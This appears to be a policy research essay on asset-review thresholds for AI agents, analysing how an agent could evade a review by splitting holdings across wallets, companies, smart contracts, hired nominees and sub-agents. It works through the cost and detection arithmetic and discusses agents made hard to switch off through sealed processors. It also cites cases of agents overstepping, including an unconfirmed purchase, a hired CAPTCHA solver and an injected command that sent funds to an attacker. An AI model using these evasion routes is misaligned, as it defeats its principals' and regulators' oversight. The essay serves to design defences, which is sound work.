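# How AI agents could avoid asset reviews by splitting their holdings, and whether adding the holdings up can stop it

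## Review thresholds for assets held by AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. Some agents now handle money. An agent's holdings are the money, cryptocurrency and other assets whose use it can decide, whoever is recorded as their owner. A review threshold is a stated amount of holdings at which someone must check where the assets came from, what they pay for, and whether the agent still follows the instructions of its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

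If the reviewer checks each account separately, an agent with ten accounts can control almost ten times the threshold without being reviewed. Dividing holdings to keep each part below the threshold is called splitting. It resembles the older financial offence of structuring, which is breaking up transactions to avoid a reporting duty. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000. A customer with $18,000 who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Thursday so that the bank files no report commits the offence, even if he earned the money legally.

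The natural way to counter splitting has two steps. Attribution identifies the controller of each holding, meaning the agent or person that actually decides what happens to it. Aggregation then adds up everything attributed to the same controller, and the threshold applies to the total.

### How an agent comes to control assets

The simplest arrangement is for the principal to lend the agent an account. A user gives the agent a card number or bank password and tells it to buy something. Peter Denton's September 2025 post, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, notes that Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had all announced plans to build payments into agent products. It also describes how OpenAI's agent, Operator, spent $31 of a Washington Post journalist's money on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without first asking him to confirm. The journalist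 was the holder of record, meaning the person named on the account, but the agent was the controller during the purchase. Once an agent has signed in with the customer's own password, the bank's computers cannot distinguish it from the customer, according to The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

An agent can also work through an account at a cryptocurrency exchange or a hosted wallet service, which keeps the cryptographic keys and takes instructions from the agent. A person or firm normally has to pass an identity check to open the account, so the company has a name on file, but it may not be the name of whoever directs the agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, interprets international anti-money-laundering guidance as making the platform's operator responsible for customer identification for all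 the agents on its platform.

The third route is a wallet, the keys that control cryptocurrency at one or more blockchain addresses. Whoever has the keys can move the money. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes the typical autonomous agent as controlling its own wallet, from which it can swap tokens or lend without a human approving each transaction. These agents deal mostly in stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to an ordinary currency, and nobody can reverse a mistaken payment.

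How much control the agent has depends on the wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a bare key, which gives its possessor unlimited control, suits agents poorly, and that their wallets should carry delegated authority, with spending caps, time limits, lists of approved counterparties, human approval above a set amount, and a way for the principal to revoke access. *Governance by Design* (2026) lists existing products of this sort, including Coinbase's Agentic Wallets and Privy's smart wallets, and describes Privy's as offering spend limits, counterparty lists and time locks. Wu reports that most deployments include some preset limits.

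### Why growing holdings might be worth checking

The usual argument for watching an agent's resources goes back to papers by Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). An agent with almost any goal, such as fetching coffee, proving theorems or selling shoes, will do better if it keeps running and will usually do better with more resources. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these intermediate goals, whatever their final goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes acquiring tools and resources among such goals.

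*Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (Pearson, 2026) applies the point to money. An agent with goals in the outside world needs hardware and human labour, which cost money. Even an agent that only wants to read Proust all day needs computing power. So if an agent has acquired a goal that its principal never gave it, its holdings might well grow, and reviewers can check its balance much more easily than its goals.

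Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The first is that certain things would make an agent more likely to reach its goals, for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others for one. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. A reviewer who shows that money is useful to an agent has therefore not shown what the agent will do to get it.

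Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis but still reaches a limited result. He models an agent that maximises expected utility, and represents ignorance about its goals by drawing its utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A goal is convergent if most of the functions drawn this way make it rational to pursue. Power is convergent on several definitions, but Tarsney proves that no convergent goal ranks all the options an agent may face. For instance, an agent deciding whether to keep cash or spend it on servers may be choosing between two kinds of power, and an observer who does not know its goals cannot predict which it will choose. He argues that the thesis predicts more where an agent has a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and a wallet holding a few thousand dollars is far from giving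 an agent that chance.

A large balance is very weak evidence of an individual agent's motive. An agent that runs a company's payroll will control a lot of money on the last day of the month because its principal told it to. An agent with a bad goal will pass every check if it holds only $200.

A second reason for a threshold, which does not depend on what agents want, is that money lets an agent do more. Denton's examples are buying computing power to copy itself, paying for advertising to shift opinion, and hiring people for tasks the agent cannot complete. For example, GPT-4 hired a human through Taskrabbit in 2023 to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. On this view, the amount an agent holds measures how much harm could follow from a bad goal, an error or a thief taking over the agent. This seems a stronger reason than the first, since Thorstad's objection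 does not defeat it.

### The five parts of a review threshold

Anyone who writes a review threshold has to decide whose holdings count, which assets count, what period it covers, how high to set it, and what happens when an agent reaches it.

A review threshold should count the assets an agent controls. Pearson observes that AI agents cannot legally hold assets today, so a rule that counted only what they own would count nothing. A rule that counted everything under the holder of record would include the principal's own savings. But measuring control requires deciding where one agent ends and another begins. Pearson points out that an agent is in practice a script that calls a language model. One script can call several models, and several scripts can call the same one. An agent may also start and direct sub-agents, each with its own wallet. Counting twenty of these as separate agents could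 keep each one below the threshold even when their combined holdings exceed it.

A review threshold has to specify which assets count. Cash and stablecoins are easy cases. Wu also describes tokens that pay for AI services, such as Render's, which buys time on graphics processors. If the rule leaves these tokens out, an agent could accumulate the means to buy AI services without triggering a review. Volatile assets are difficult for another reason: an agent that saved in Bitcoin could cross a dollar threshold overnight because the price rose. Wu cites a Bitcoin Policy Institute experiment in which 36 language models made monetary decisions across 9,000 scenarios. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and Bitcoin as a long-term store of value 79% of the time, though the scenarios were hypothetical.

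Nearly all existing controls limit how much an agent can move rather than how much it can hold. The sample settings for a cautious agent in Alqithami's *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) cap each transaction at $10,000 and each day's total at $50,000. Under those caps, a wallet could hold $5 million and send out $1.5 million over thirty days. A limit on holdings can also miss assets if it is checked only on the last day of the month, because they may have passed through on other days. The rule-maker must therefore choose whether to apply the limit to a snapshot of the balance, its peak or its average.

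A low review threshold would cover every shopping assistant with a credit card, while a high one would miss agents that could already rent a good deal of computing power. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* recommends that a professional approve certain actions before an agent carries them out. The recommendation refers to actions that "move large sums" but gives no number. Pearson explores, as a thought experiment, requiring agents that nobody can trace to an accountable person to hold capital, so that fines can be collected from them. The reviewer would then have to set the threshold well above the required minimum, because these agents would need to hold at least that much to operate.

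The mildest consequence of crossing a review threshold is a flag for someone to look at. A stricter one is an evaluation, which tests what the agent can and will do. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) proposes testing agents' ability to use blockchains before deployment, and crossing a threshold would be a second occasion to test them. The harshest consequence is a restriction, such as a frozen wallet or a lower spending cap. Harsher consequences protect more, but they also give both the agent and its principal more reason to stay under the threshold. A principal who stands to lose a week's trading during an evaluation might prefer several small wallets to one large one.

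Holdings are only one possible trigger for a review. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, notes that existing regulations often use the scale of computation as a proxy for potential harm. He argues that this misses agents whose abilities come mainly from computation at the time of use, and proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would measure three properties from a model's internal activations (rigid preferences, independent operation and persistence towards goals) and set limits on them. Moving money between wallets would not change either measure. However, Boddy and Joseph concede that their method still needs empirical validation, whereas banks and blockchains already record balances.

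### The Bank Underground proposal

Denton's post is the fullest case so far for governing agents through the financial system. He works in the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division, and the post appeared on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff publish views that may challenge its policy. The blog states that these views are not necessarily the Bank's, so it would be wrong to cite the proposal as British policy.

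Denton observes that most efforts to control AI act before deployment, through the chips needed to train large models. Chips make a good control point because governments can detect, count and withhold them, and few firms supply them. But a finished model becomes more capable when someone gives it tools, and access to money is one such tool. Denton argues that payments share the useful features of chips. They can be counted, and they pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems that can observe and block transactions. Governments already use these firms to enforce sanctions and anti-money-laundering law. He thinks enforcement would not have to be perfect, as long as it made unwanted behaviour difficult enough.

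He sketches a two-tier system that leaves people's own finances alone and fences off those of agents. Its possible parts are:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control;
- tighter management of the software interfaces through which agents reach payment services;
- restrictions on purpose, or caps on volume or value, for those wallets;
- flagging and escalation of unusual transactions that agents initiate;
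- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

These measures could all be loosened if fears about agents prove overstated. Denton suggests that a central bank might hold the emergency powers while consumer regulators keep the register, or that a new authority might handle everything.

Denton considers the objection that agents could avoid review by holding cryptocurrency. He replies that most meaningful economic activity still runs through regulated finance, so authorities can watch the points where cryptocurrency and ordinary money are exchanged for each other. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes US regulation as applying mainly at those points, because 2013 guidance from the Treasury's financial-crime unit put duties on exchangers and administrators of virtual currency and not on its users. Denton's reply is reasonable as long as agents must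 convert cryptocurrency to buy what they need, but it weakens as more sellers accept stablecoins directly.

Denton's caps apply to individual wallets, and he gives no amounts. He does not discuss an agent that controls several registered wallets, each within its cap, or one registered wallet and several unregistered ones. He proposes flagging unusual transactions, which is close to a review, but he never proposes a review that begins when an agent's total holdings reach a set sum.

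### Rules in force in late 2026

No law or published company policy in force in late November 2026 appears to require anyone to review an AI agent because its holdings have reached a given amount. Banks and exchanges do not publish all their internal controls, so a private rule of this kind may exist. Such thresholds are mostly a possibility for the future, and the closest existing rules cover other matters.

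One group of laws and bills concerns ownership. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI systems legal personhood, as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) recounts, and other states have bills pending. Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from owning property, according to the legislature's official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), and KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) describes a similar bill in Missouri. Such laws determine who the owner is, but they don't address an agent that controls a wallet it does not own.

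Argentina has taken a limited step in the other direction. President Javier Milei announced a bill for "non-human corporations" in June 2026, but it had not become law by late September. Critics in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void. Corporate lawyers in CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* (2026) pointed out that the text still requires a human administrator.

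Registration and licensing rules do not depend on an agent's assets either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) names one actual step towards registering agents, the European Union's registration requirement for providers of certain high-risk AI systems, which depends on what a system is for. According to *SoK*, no jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions. A platform that hosts wallets may well have to investigate a customer with a suspiciously large balance, but it would be investigating the customer rather than the agent. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that Sheldon Mills of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority expects agents to manage people's money "within agreed limits" and thinks the regulator needs greater authority to keep up.

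Banks have acted fastest, mostly by shutting agents out. In October 2026, weeks after Meta launched its Muse assistant, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab each said they would not let outside agents transact in customers' accounts. Schwab's chief executive said the firm was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move client money. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). Wells Fargo, by contrast, permits agents at the customer's own risk under terms effective from 24 November, and treats their instructions as the customer's. Realtid's *Bankerna* (2026) reports that the bank states it neither monitors nor reviews the agents' transactions. These policies determine who may log in and who bears the loss, regardless of the size of the balance.

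A legislator who wanted to add a threshold now would have little evidence for choosing its level. Wu finds that the data needed to assess how much agents do on blockchains barely exist, so nobody can yet say how many agents would be reviewed at a threshold of $10,000 or $1 million.

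## How splitting defeats a limit applied to each account

An agent can get around a per-account limit set at any level by using more accounts. Suppose an agent controls holdings worth W, and a reviewer examines every account that holds T or more. The agent escapes review if it divides W equally among floor(W/T) + 1 accounts, where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number.

Suppose an agent's total holdings, W, are $1,000,000, and the reviewer examines every account that holds at least T, which is $10,000. If the agent splits its holdings evenly across 100 accounts, each holds exactly $10,000 and the reviewer examines them all. With 101 accounts, each holds about $9,901 and the reviewer examines none.

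If each account costs $50 to open and run, the agent pays $5,050, about half a percent of its holdings. Halving the threshold to $5,000 raises the number of accounts to 201 and the cost to only $10,050. It also subjects every honest agent with between $5,000 and $10,000 in one account to a review. To make splitting cost a tenth of the holdings, the rule-maker would have to lower the threshold to about $500.

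Even these figures may be too high, because accounts can share some of what they need. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) study systems that require something costly for each identity, such as a verified phone number. In their simplest model, a shared item costs K and supports up to m accounts, and each account costs a further c. Without sharing, g accounts cost g(K + c). With sharing, they cost K × ceil(g/m) + gc, where "ceil" means rounding up. If $45 of the $50 per account in the example buys something that five accounts can share, the agent needs 21 of these items for its 101 accounts, and its total cost falls from $5,050 to $1,450.

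Maleki and colleagues applied their model to prices that an earlier study had recorded for Google accounts in 2013 and 2014. They assumed that each phone number was used to verify five accounts, which is a lower bound on the reuse that the earlier study observed. On that assumption, anyone who counted a separate phone verification for every account would have overestimated the cost of a large set by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. These factors are a poor guide to costs today, because the prices are old and reuse may have been higher. But a regulator who multiplies the price of one account by the number of accounts could make the same mistake.

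Higher prices can also raise costs for honest users without affecting splitters. In one version of the model, a one-cent rise in the price of a verification code made a single honest account more expensive but didn't affect the splitter's costs, because the splitter was using SIM cards instead.

### When splitting pays

An agent that weighs its options will split its holdings when it expects a review to be worse for it than the combined drawbacks of paying for the accounts, losing some control and risking detection. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) describes a similar trade-off for money launderers, who weigh their expected punishment against the trouble of managing many small transactions. The agent loses more control by hiring people to hold the money than by using wallets, because a hired person can steal it.

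Suppose the agent in the example thinks a review has a 5% chance of ending with all its money frozen. Its expected loss from a review is then $50,000. The accounts cost $5,050, and the agent expects to lose another $10,000 through weaker control, so splitting pays only if the expected loss from detection is less than $34,950. If detection would cost it the whole $1 million, the chance of detection must be below about 3.5%.

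If the review would only delay some trades, at a cost of $500, splitting does not pay. So when a review is mild, the agents that still have a reason to split are mainly those that expect the reviewer to find something, and these are the agents a reviewer would most want to examine.

### Sybil attacks and cheap identities

A limit on each account is vulnerable to something like what computer scientists call the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, Douceur considered a computer that knows the others on a network only through their messages. Without a trusted authority, two identities can directly show that they are distinct only by performing a task that one party could not perform alone.

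Douceur proved four results about such tests:

- A party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as at least ten participants.
- If the tests take place at different times, one party can present any number of identities, because it can reuse the same resources for each.
- If accepted identities may vouch for new ones, a large or rich enough group can vouch for any number of false ones.
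- If the members of the network do not coordinate when they test, even the weakest participant may be able to pass as several by approaching different members in turn.

He concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under conditions no large network could realistically meet, such as everyone having nearly equal resources.

The first two results apply fairly directly to wallets. Suppose a rule required an agent to show a $1,000 deposit for each wallet. An agent with $1,000,000 could easily do this for 101 wallets. If the reviewer checked the wallets on different days, the agent could show the same $1,000 each time.

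Banks are in a better position, because they can rely on a trusted authority when they check passports. But ten people with genuine passports may all be following one agent's instructions.

The problem is worse with AI agents, because copying one costs almost nothing. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a shared knowledge base in which each new identity starts with very little influence, and proves a limit on how much influence each false identity can add. It acknowledges that the limit protects less against agents than against people, since one adversary can start thousands of agents. Some systems use biometrics or social connections to check that each account belongs to a different human. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that these checks do not work for agents, and that no current standard guarantees that agents count as distinct entities.

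*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agent identities had been registered in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). This shows that agent identities are easy to create, but not that anyone is using them to evade a limit. Many of these people may have had innocent reasons for running several agents, and the researchers may have missed some principals.

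A case about concert tickets shows how a limit on each account can fail. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker, alleging that it had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets for one Taylor Swift concert. That averaged 5.6 tickets per account, below the limit of six per buyer. Ticketmaster checked accounts, cards, network addresses and phone numbers, but the FTC alleges that the broker had thousands of accounts and card numbers and disguised its network addresses. Key Investment Group had already sued to block the investigation, saying that it used no bots and had not broken the law on ticket sales (Claims Journal, 2025).

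Limits that do not depend on the number of identities can resist splitting. In the payment system that Zhang and colleagues propose, each agent caps the trust it extends to another, and payments must follow these links of trust. If honest agents have extended only two links of $10 each to an attacker's group, they can have at most $20 at risk there at any time, however many identities the attacker adds. This protects the agents that pay but does not measure how much the attacker holds.

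### The risk that one account exposes the rest

More accounts also give investigators more opportunities to trace one to the agent. Suppose they have an independent 1% chance of tracing each account. The chance that they trace none of the 101 accounts is 0.99^101, or about 36%. If halving the threshold raises the number of accounts to 201, that chance falls to about 13%. On these assumptions, the added risk of exposure hurts the agent much more than the extra $5,000 in costs.

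It is unrealistic to assume that investigators would find each account independently, because one agent probably opened them all by the same method. Investigators may therefore find all the accounts or none, depending on whether they recognise the method. In the extreme case, where these are the only two outcomes, the agent has a 99% chance of keeping every account hidden and a 1% chance of losing everything. With the costs assumed earlier, splitting would still pay.

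The result changes if investigators have an independent 1% chance of tracing each account, but tracing any one leads them to all the others. The chance that the whole million is exposed is then 64%, far above the 3.5% at which splitting stops being worthwhile. To stay below 3.5%, the agent would have to reduce the chance of each account being traced to about 1 in 2,800. Being able to follow one account to the next therefore helps a reviewer a great deal, even if the first is hard to trace.

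Some evidence suggests that accounts with a common controller leave common traces. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined reviewers in ERC-8004, a system of public blockchain registries that record agents' identities and ratings. It traced each reviewer's address to the address that first funded it. Shared funders linked 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Chain and 90.6% on Base to suspected coordinated groups. A shared funder does not prove a shared controller, since a cryptocurrency exchange may fund many unrelated customers. These reviewers may also have made little effort to hide the link, whereas an agent avoiding an asset review would have reason to hide it.

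Sharing resources makes this problem worse for the agent. If five accounts use one phone number, the agent saves the cost of four numbers, but an investigator who obtains that number has a lead to all five accounts. Separate resources are safer for the agent but raise the cost back towards the full $50 per account.

### Splitting over time and across assets

An agent may not need many accounts if it can briefly reduce its holdings when the reviewer measures them. The largest banks can have a reason to do the same. International rules require them to hold extra capital, which rises in steps with a score for each bank's importance to the financial system. Banks report the data for this score as of the end of their business year, so a bank near a step can benefit from shrinking briefly at that time. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, estimate that this incentive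 explains around half of the year-end fall in banks' over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that they trade directly with each other or with clients. The effect amounts to about 3% to 5% of global activity.

In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024), which sets international banking standards, proposed using averages over the year instead. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three financial industry groups, replied that the proposal lacked robust evidence of such behaviour. Their members include banks that would have to report more under the change, but the size of the effect is still in dispute.

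An agent can also keep its balance low by spending quickly. If it receives $9,000 every morning and spends it by evening, almost $3.3 million will pass through its account in a year without the balance ever reaching $10,000. The agent would comply with a $10,000 limit on holdings, yet it could buy a great deal of computing power.

Holdings can also change after a check. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) studied public purchasing in Colombia, where officials may use quicker and less competitive procedures for contracts below certain values. Officials can increase a contract's value by up to half after awarding it. Of the contracts that officials had apparently kept just below the value requiring an open tender, 46.2% ended above it. Similarly, a reviewer who checked an agent's account only when it opened would miss any later growth past the limit.

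An agent can also divide its holdings by asset type. Suppose the rule applies the $10,000 threshold separately to five kinds of asset in each account. The agent can then put almost $50,000 in each account, so it needs 21 accounts instead of 101, at a cost of $1,050.

Restricting one kind of transaction may also push activity into another. Colombia bans most direct contracting, in which officials choose a supplier without competition, for four months before a presidential election. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that direct contracting rose by 209% in the two weeks before the ban and fell by 95% during it. Small purchases, which remained legal, rose by 18% during the ban.

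### Clustering just below the threshold

The 101 accounts in the example would all hold within 1% of the threshold, which is a strange pattern. Economists call this kind of clustering "bunching", and they measure it by estimating how many cases would lie near a cut-off if nobody were responding to it.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found evidence of splitting in Colombian data, where 49,631 more purchases than expected fell just below the limit for small purchases. This excess made up 86% of all purchases in the last 5% below the limit. The limit changes every January with the minimum wage, and the cluster moves with it, so a preference for round numbers cannot explain most of the pattern.

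Splitting explains little of this clustering, however. The researchers looked for related purchases by the same public body within 45 days. Purchases just below the limit were no more likely to have a related purchase than those far from it. They were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have one from the same supplier, on a base of 2%. Officials may instead have lowered the estimated value of a single purchase or moved purchases from other procedures. A cluster below a review threshold would therefore be good evidence that agents or their principals were responding to the threshold, but weak evidence that any particular one was splitting its holdings.

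Jensen and colleagues developed a similar test for banks, whose internal thresholds for flagging transactions are confidential. It compares the number of transactions on each side of the threshold with a smooth estimate. They found no sign of splitting in data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank. Criminals may not have known the thresholds, or they may have stayed well below them. The test assumes that splitters have a reason to stay close to the threshold, an assumption the researchers acknowledge they did not test.

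That assumption may hold less well for software. A person who makes deposits by hand wants as few as possible, whereas an agent can manage another hundred accounts with little extra effort. If the agent in the example knew that reviewers looked for clusters, it could vary the amounts around an average of $5,000. It would then need 200 accounts, which would cost $10,000 and increase its risk of exposure. The clustering test would have roughly the same effect on this agent as halving the threshold, without subjecting honest agents with $7,000 to a review.

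A single agent might not need even that precaution. In a simulation with 250,000 transactions, Jensen and colleagues replaced 249 large transactions with 554 smaller ones, and two of the three versions of their test detected the change. In a smaller simulation, with 50,000 transactions and 106 added, none did. One agent's 101 accounts could easily go unnoticed among the hundreds of thousands at a large bank.

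## Where split holdings can sit: wallets, intermediaries, hired people and sub-agents

An agent can keep parts of its holdings in its own wallets, with intermediaries (such as exchanges, companies and smart contracts), with people it pays to hold them, or with sub-agents. Each choice hides a different link between the money and the agent. But the agent still needs some way to direct the money, such as a key, a password, a regular payment or an instruction, and a reviewer can look for it. If the agent gave up every means of control, the money would no longer be part of its holdings.

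### Wallets

Anyone can look up the balance and payment history of a Bitcoin or Ethereum address. If the agent in the earlier example spreads $1,000,000 over 101 wallets, a reviewer can see 101 balances of about $9,901 each. But the ledger does not record who has the keys, or even whether a person or a program signs the payments.

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that cryptocurrency creates three dangers that ordinary money does not. The first, autonomy, is that no bank stands between the agent and its payments, so nobody can easily halt or reverse them. The second, anonymity, is that observers may be unable to tie a harmful payment to a particular agent, or to notice that an agent made it. The third, automaticity, comes from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when set conditions are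 met. A supplier who uses such a contract does not have to trust the agent or know that it is an AI.

Anonymity makes it possible to split holdings across wallets. Autonomy matters later, when a reviewer has found a wallet and wants to act on it.

Marino and Juels concede that all this has gaps. Exchanges can identify customers who convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, the public ledger sometimes reveals who people are, and stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a given address. Freezing is useful against agents because they deal mostly in stablecoins, but an issuer can freeze only the addresses it knows about. If it learns of one wallet out of 101, it can freeze only the $9,901 in that wallet.

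By using wallets, the agent mainly gives up protection against mistakes and theft. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Another agent, AIXBT, sent an attacker about $100,000 in cryptocurrency after the attacker slipped it a command. A bank might have reversed either payment.

Splitting helps with the first kind of accident, since Lobstar Wilde could not have sent $450,000 from a wallet that held $9,901. A careful principal might therefore divide an agent's money for safety rather than to avoid a review, and the ledger would look much the same in either case.

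Small wallets are also awkward for large purchases. To buy $200,000 of computing equipment, the agent would have to draw on at least 21 of its wallets. If they all paid the same seller in the same week, the ledger would permanently record a connection between them. An agent that made only small purchases, such as an hour of computing time, would leave less evidence linking its wallets.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

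The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI agents with cryptocurrency and decentralisation. It does not claim that they are about to appear, and it says researchers still need to work out which of these threats are realistic and what would reduce them.

An agent with its own wallet still runs on a computer, and whoever operates that computer can switch it off. To get around this, the agent would need other technologies that the survey describes. One is the trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can hide a program and its data, including any keys. Another is the blockchain, which many computers run together and which is meant to keep serving users even if some operators try to block them. Marino and Juels point to a partnership between ElizaOS, a framework for building agents, and the blockchain network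 Oasis. The partnership lets developers run agents inside sealed environments on Oasis. Marino and Juels argue that there may be no way to identify or disable an agent that is both pseudonymous and decentralised.

Such an agent may be less robust than it sounds. A sealed processor stops its owner from reading the agent's keys, but the owner can still switch the processor off, so the agent would have to keep paying several hosts. According to the survey, many cryptocurrency projects are also decentralised only in name, so an apparently unstoppable agent may depend on one company that a regulator can contact.

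If one did exist, attribution would not be enough. A reviewer might correctly add up all 101 wallets and still find no account to freeze and no operator to question. The remaining options would be to act on the businesses the agent pays, particularly its hosts, or on the exchanges and stablecoin issuers it uses. Stopping the agent could also leave the money inaccessible if the only copy of the keys was inside the sealed processor.

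### Exchanges and payment firms that check identity

An account at an exchange or payment firm leaves a much fuller record than a wallet does. The firm has the customer's name and usually also has identity documents and a history of logins and transfers. These records don't link the customer to the agent that gives the orders.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* observes that software cannot become a counterparty in conventional finance until someone opens an account, passes identity and money-laundering checks, obtains permissions and settles who is liable. The firm that holds the account can then refuse the agent's payments, freeze its balance or hand over its records. Marino and Juels warn that some exchanges enforce identity checks poorly, so the reliability of these records depends on the firm that keeps them.

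Identity checks let an exchange add up all the accounts in one customer's name, so an agent gains little from opening 101 accounts that way. It needs 101 different combinations of customer and firm. If there are ten firms and they don't share balances, eleven customers with an account at each would give the agent 110 combinations, which is enough. If the firms did share balances, they would see that each of the eleven customers held about $90,900 in total, which is over the $10,000 threshold. The agent would then need 101 customers.

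If identity checks are good, an agent that wants more accounts has to find people to open them. How much harder that is depends heavily on whether firms share information with each other.

### Companies and smart contracts

A company can hold an account too. The bank then has a file on the company, and a public register may list its directors, but neither has to show who instructs the directors. The agent must pay fees, handle filings, and rely on someone with legal power over the money. Even Argentina's proposed law for AI-run companies requires a human administrator. The person with legal power over the money and the papers filed to set up the company are a reviewer's best leads.

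*Agent-to-Agent Finance* explains that in decentralised finance, where smart contracts provide services such as lending and trading, an address controlled by software can take part without anyone opening an account for it. A reviewer can see a contract's balance and the addresses that paid in, but it may be harder to establish who can take the money out.

If the agent can withdraw from a smart contract whenever it likes, the contract's balance plainly counts as part of the agent's holdings. But some contracts cannot be changed even by their creator. Suppose the agent puts $500,000 into one that pays a hosting company every month to keep the agent running. The agent can no longer spend that money on anything else, but it still benefits from the money. A rule that counted only what the agent could redirect today would leave out the whole $500,000, so the rule-maker should decide in advance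 whether money committed this way counts. Marino and Juels note that some contracts contain "escape hatches", which would let the agent or someone else regain control. A reviewer would have to read the code to find out whether a contract has one.

Pooled investments are a different problem because they can divide ownership without anyone trying to evade a rule. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes online communities whose members put money into a common fund and let an AI model or agent choose the trades. According to the survey, assets under management peaked at $22.9 million for ElizaOS, which began as an investment fund, and at $755.4 million for AIXBT. If 5,000 people owned equal shares of a $22.9 million fund, each would have $4,580. A reviewer who checked each owner would find them all well below a $10,000 threshold, even though the model controlled the whole fund.

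These funds can be hard to inspect. The survey explains that if a fund publishes its trading strategy, rivals can copy it or trade against it, so most keep the strategy private. Insiders who know it can then profit at the other members' expense. The reviewer can see the public trades but not the reason for them, and a person may be choosing them under the name of an AI.

### Hired people

An agent can also pay people, known as nominees, to hold money in their own names. Police call someone who moves criminal money through their own account a "money mule". In both cases, the bank sees a customer with a real passport and a modest balance, but not the agreement to follow someone else's orders.

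Agents can now find such people more easily through RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026. It lets agents search for workers, post tasks and pay through escrow, with the marketplace holding the fee until the requester approves the work.

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch and, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), more than 776,000 by July. In early December, its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles. If the platform's own counts are right, sign-ups almost stopped in the second half of the year.

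The amount of work is much smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 task listings that were public on 20 February. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers, at a median of $25 each. Very few places had been filled, but the paper gives two different figures, 295 places (about 2.4%) in one passage and 0.8% in a table. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no worker assigned. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid.

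It is also unclear whether agents were doing most of the hiring. Software posted 99 of the 303 listings without using the website. But a person can write such software, and an agent can operate a website, so the number of listings from AI agents could be higher or lower than 99.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, looked at the market again on 31 May and found 980 listings on RentAHuman. More than half of the sample had been cancelled. After he removed advertisements and other entries that were not tasks, 71 RentAHuman listings had an unverified label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and these came from only 19 display names. He did not measure whether anyone did the work or was paid, and RentAHuman's home page gives no figure for completed tasks.

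Anecdotes support this. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered himself for hire at $5 an hour and heard from no agents. He then applied for jobs, and after two days he had earned nothing. The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions live projects, including a laundromat managed by AI, but these are the company's own claims.

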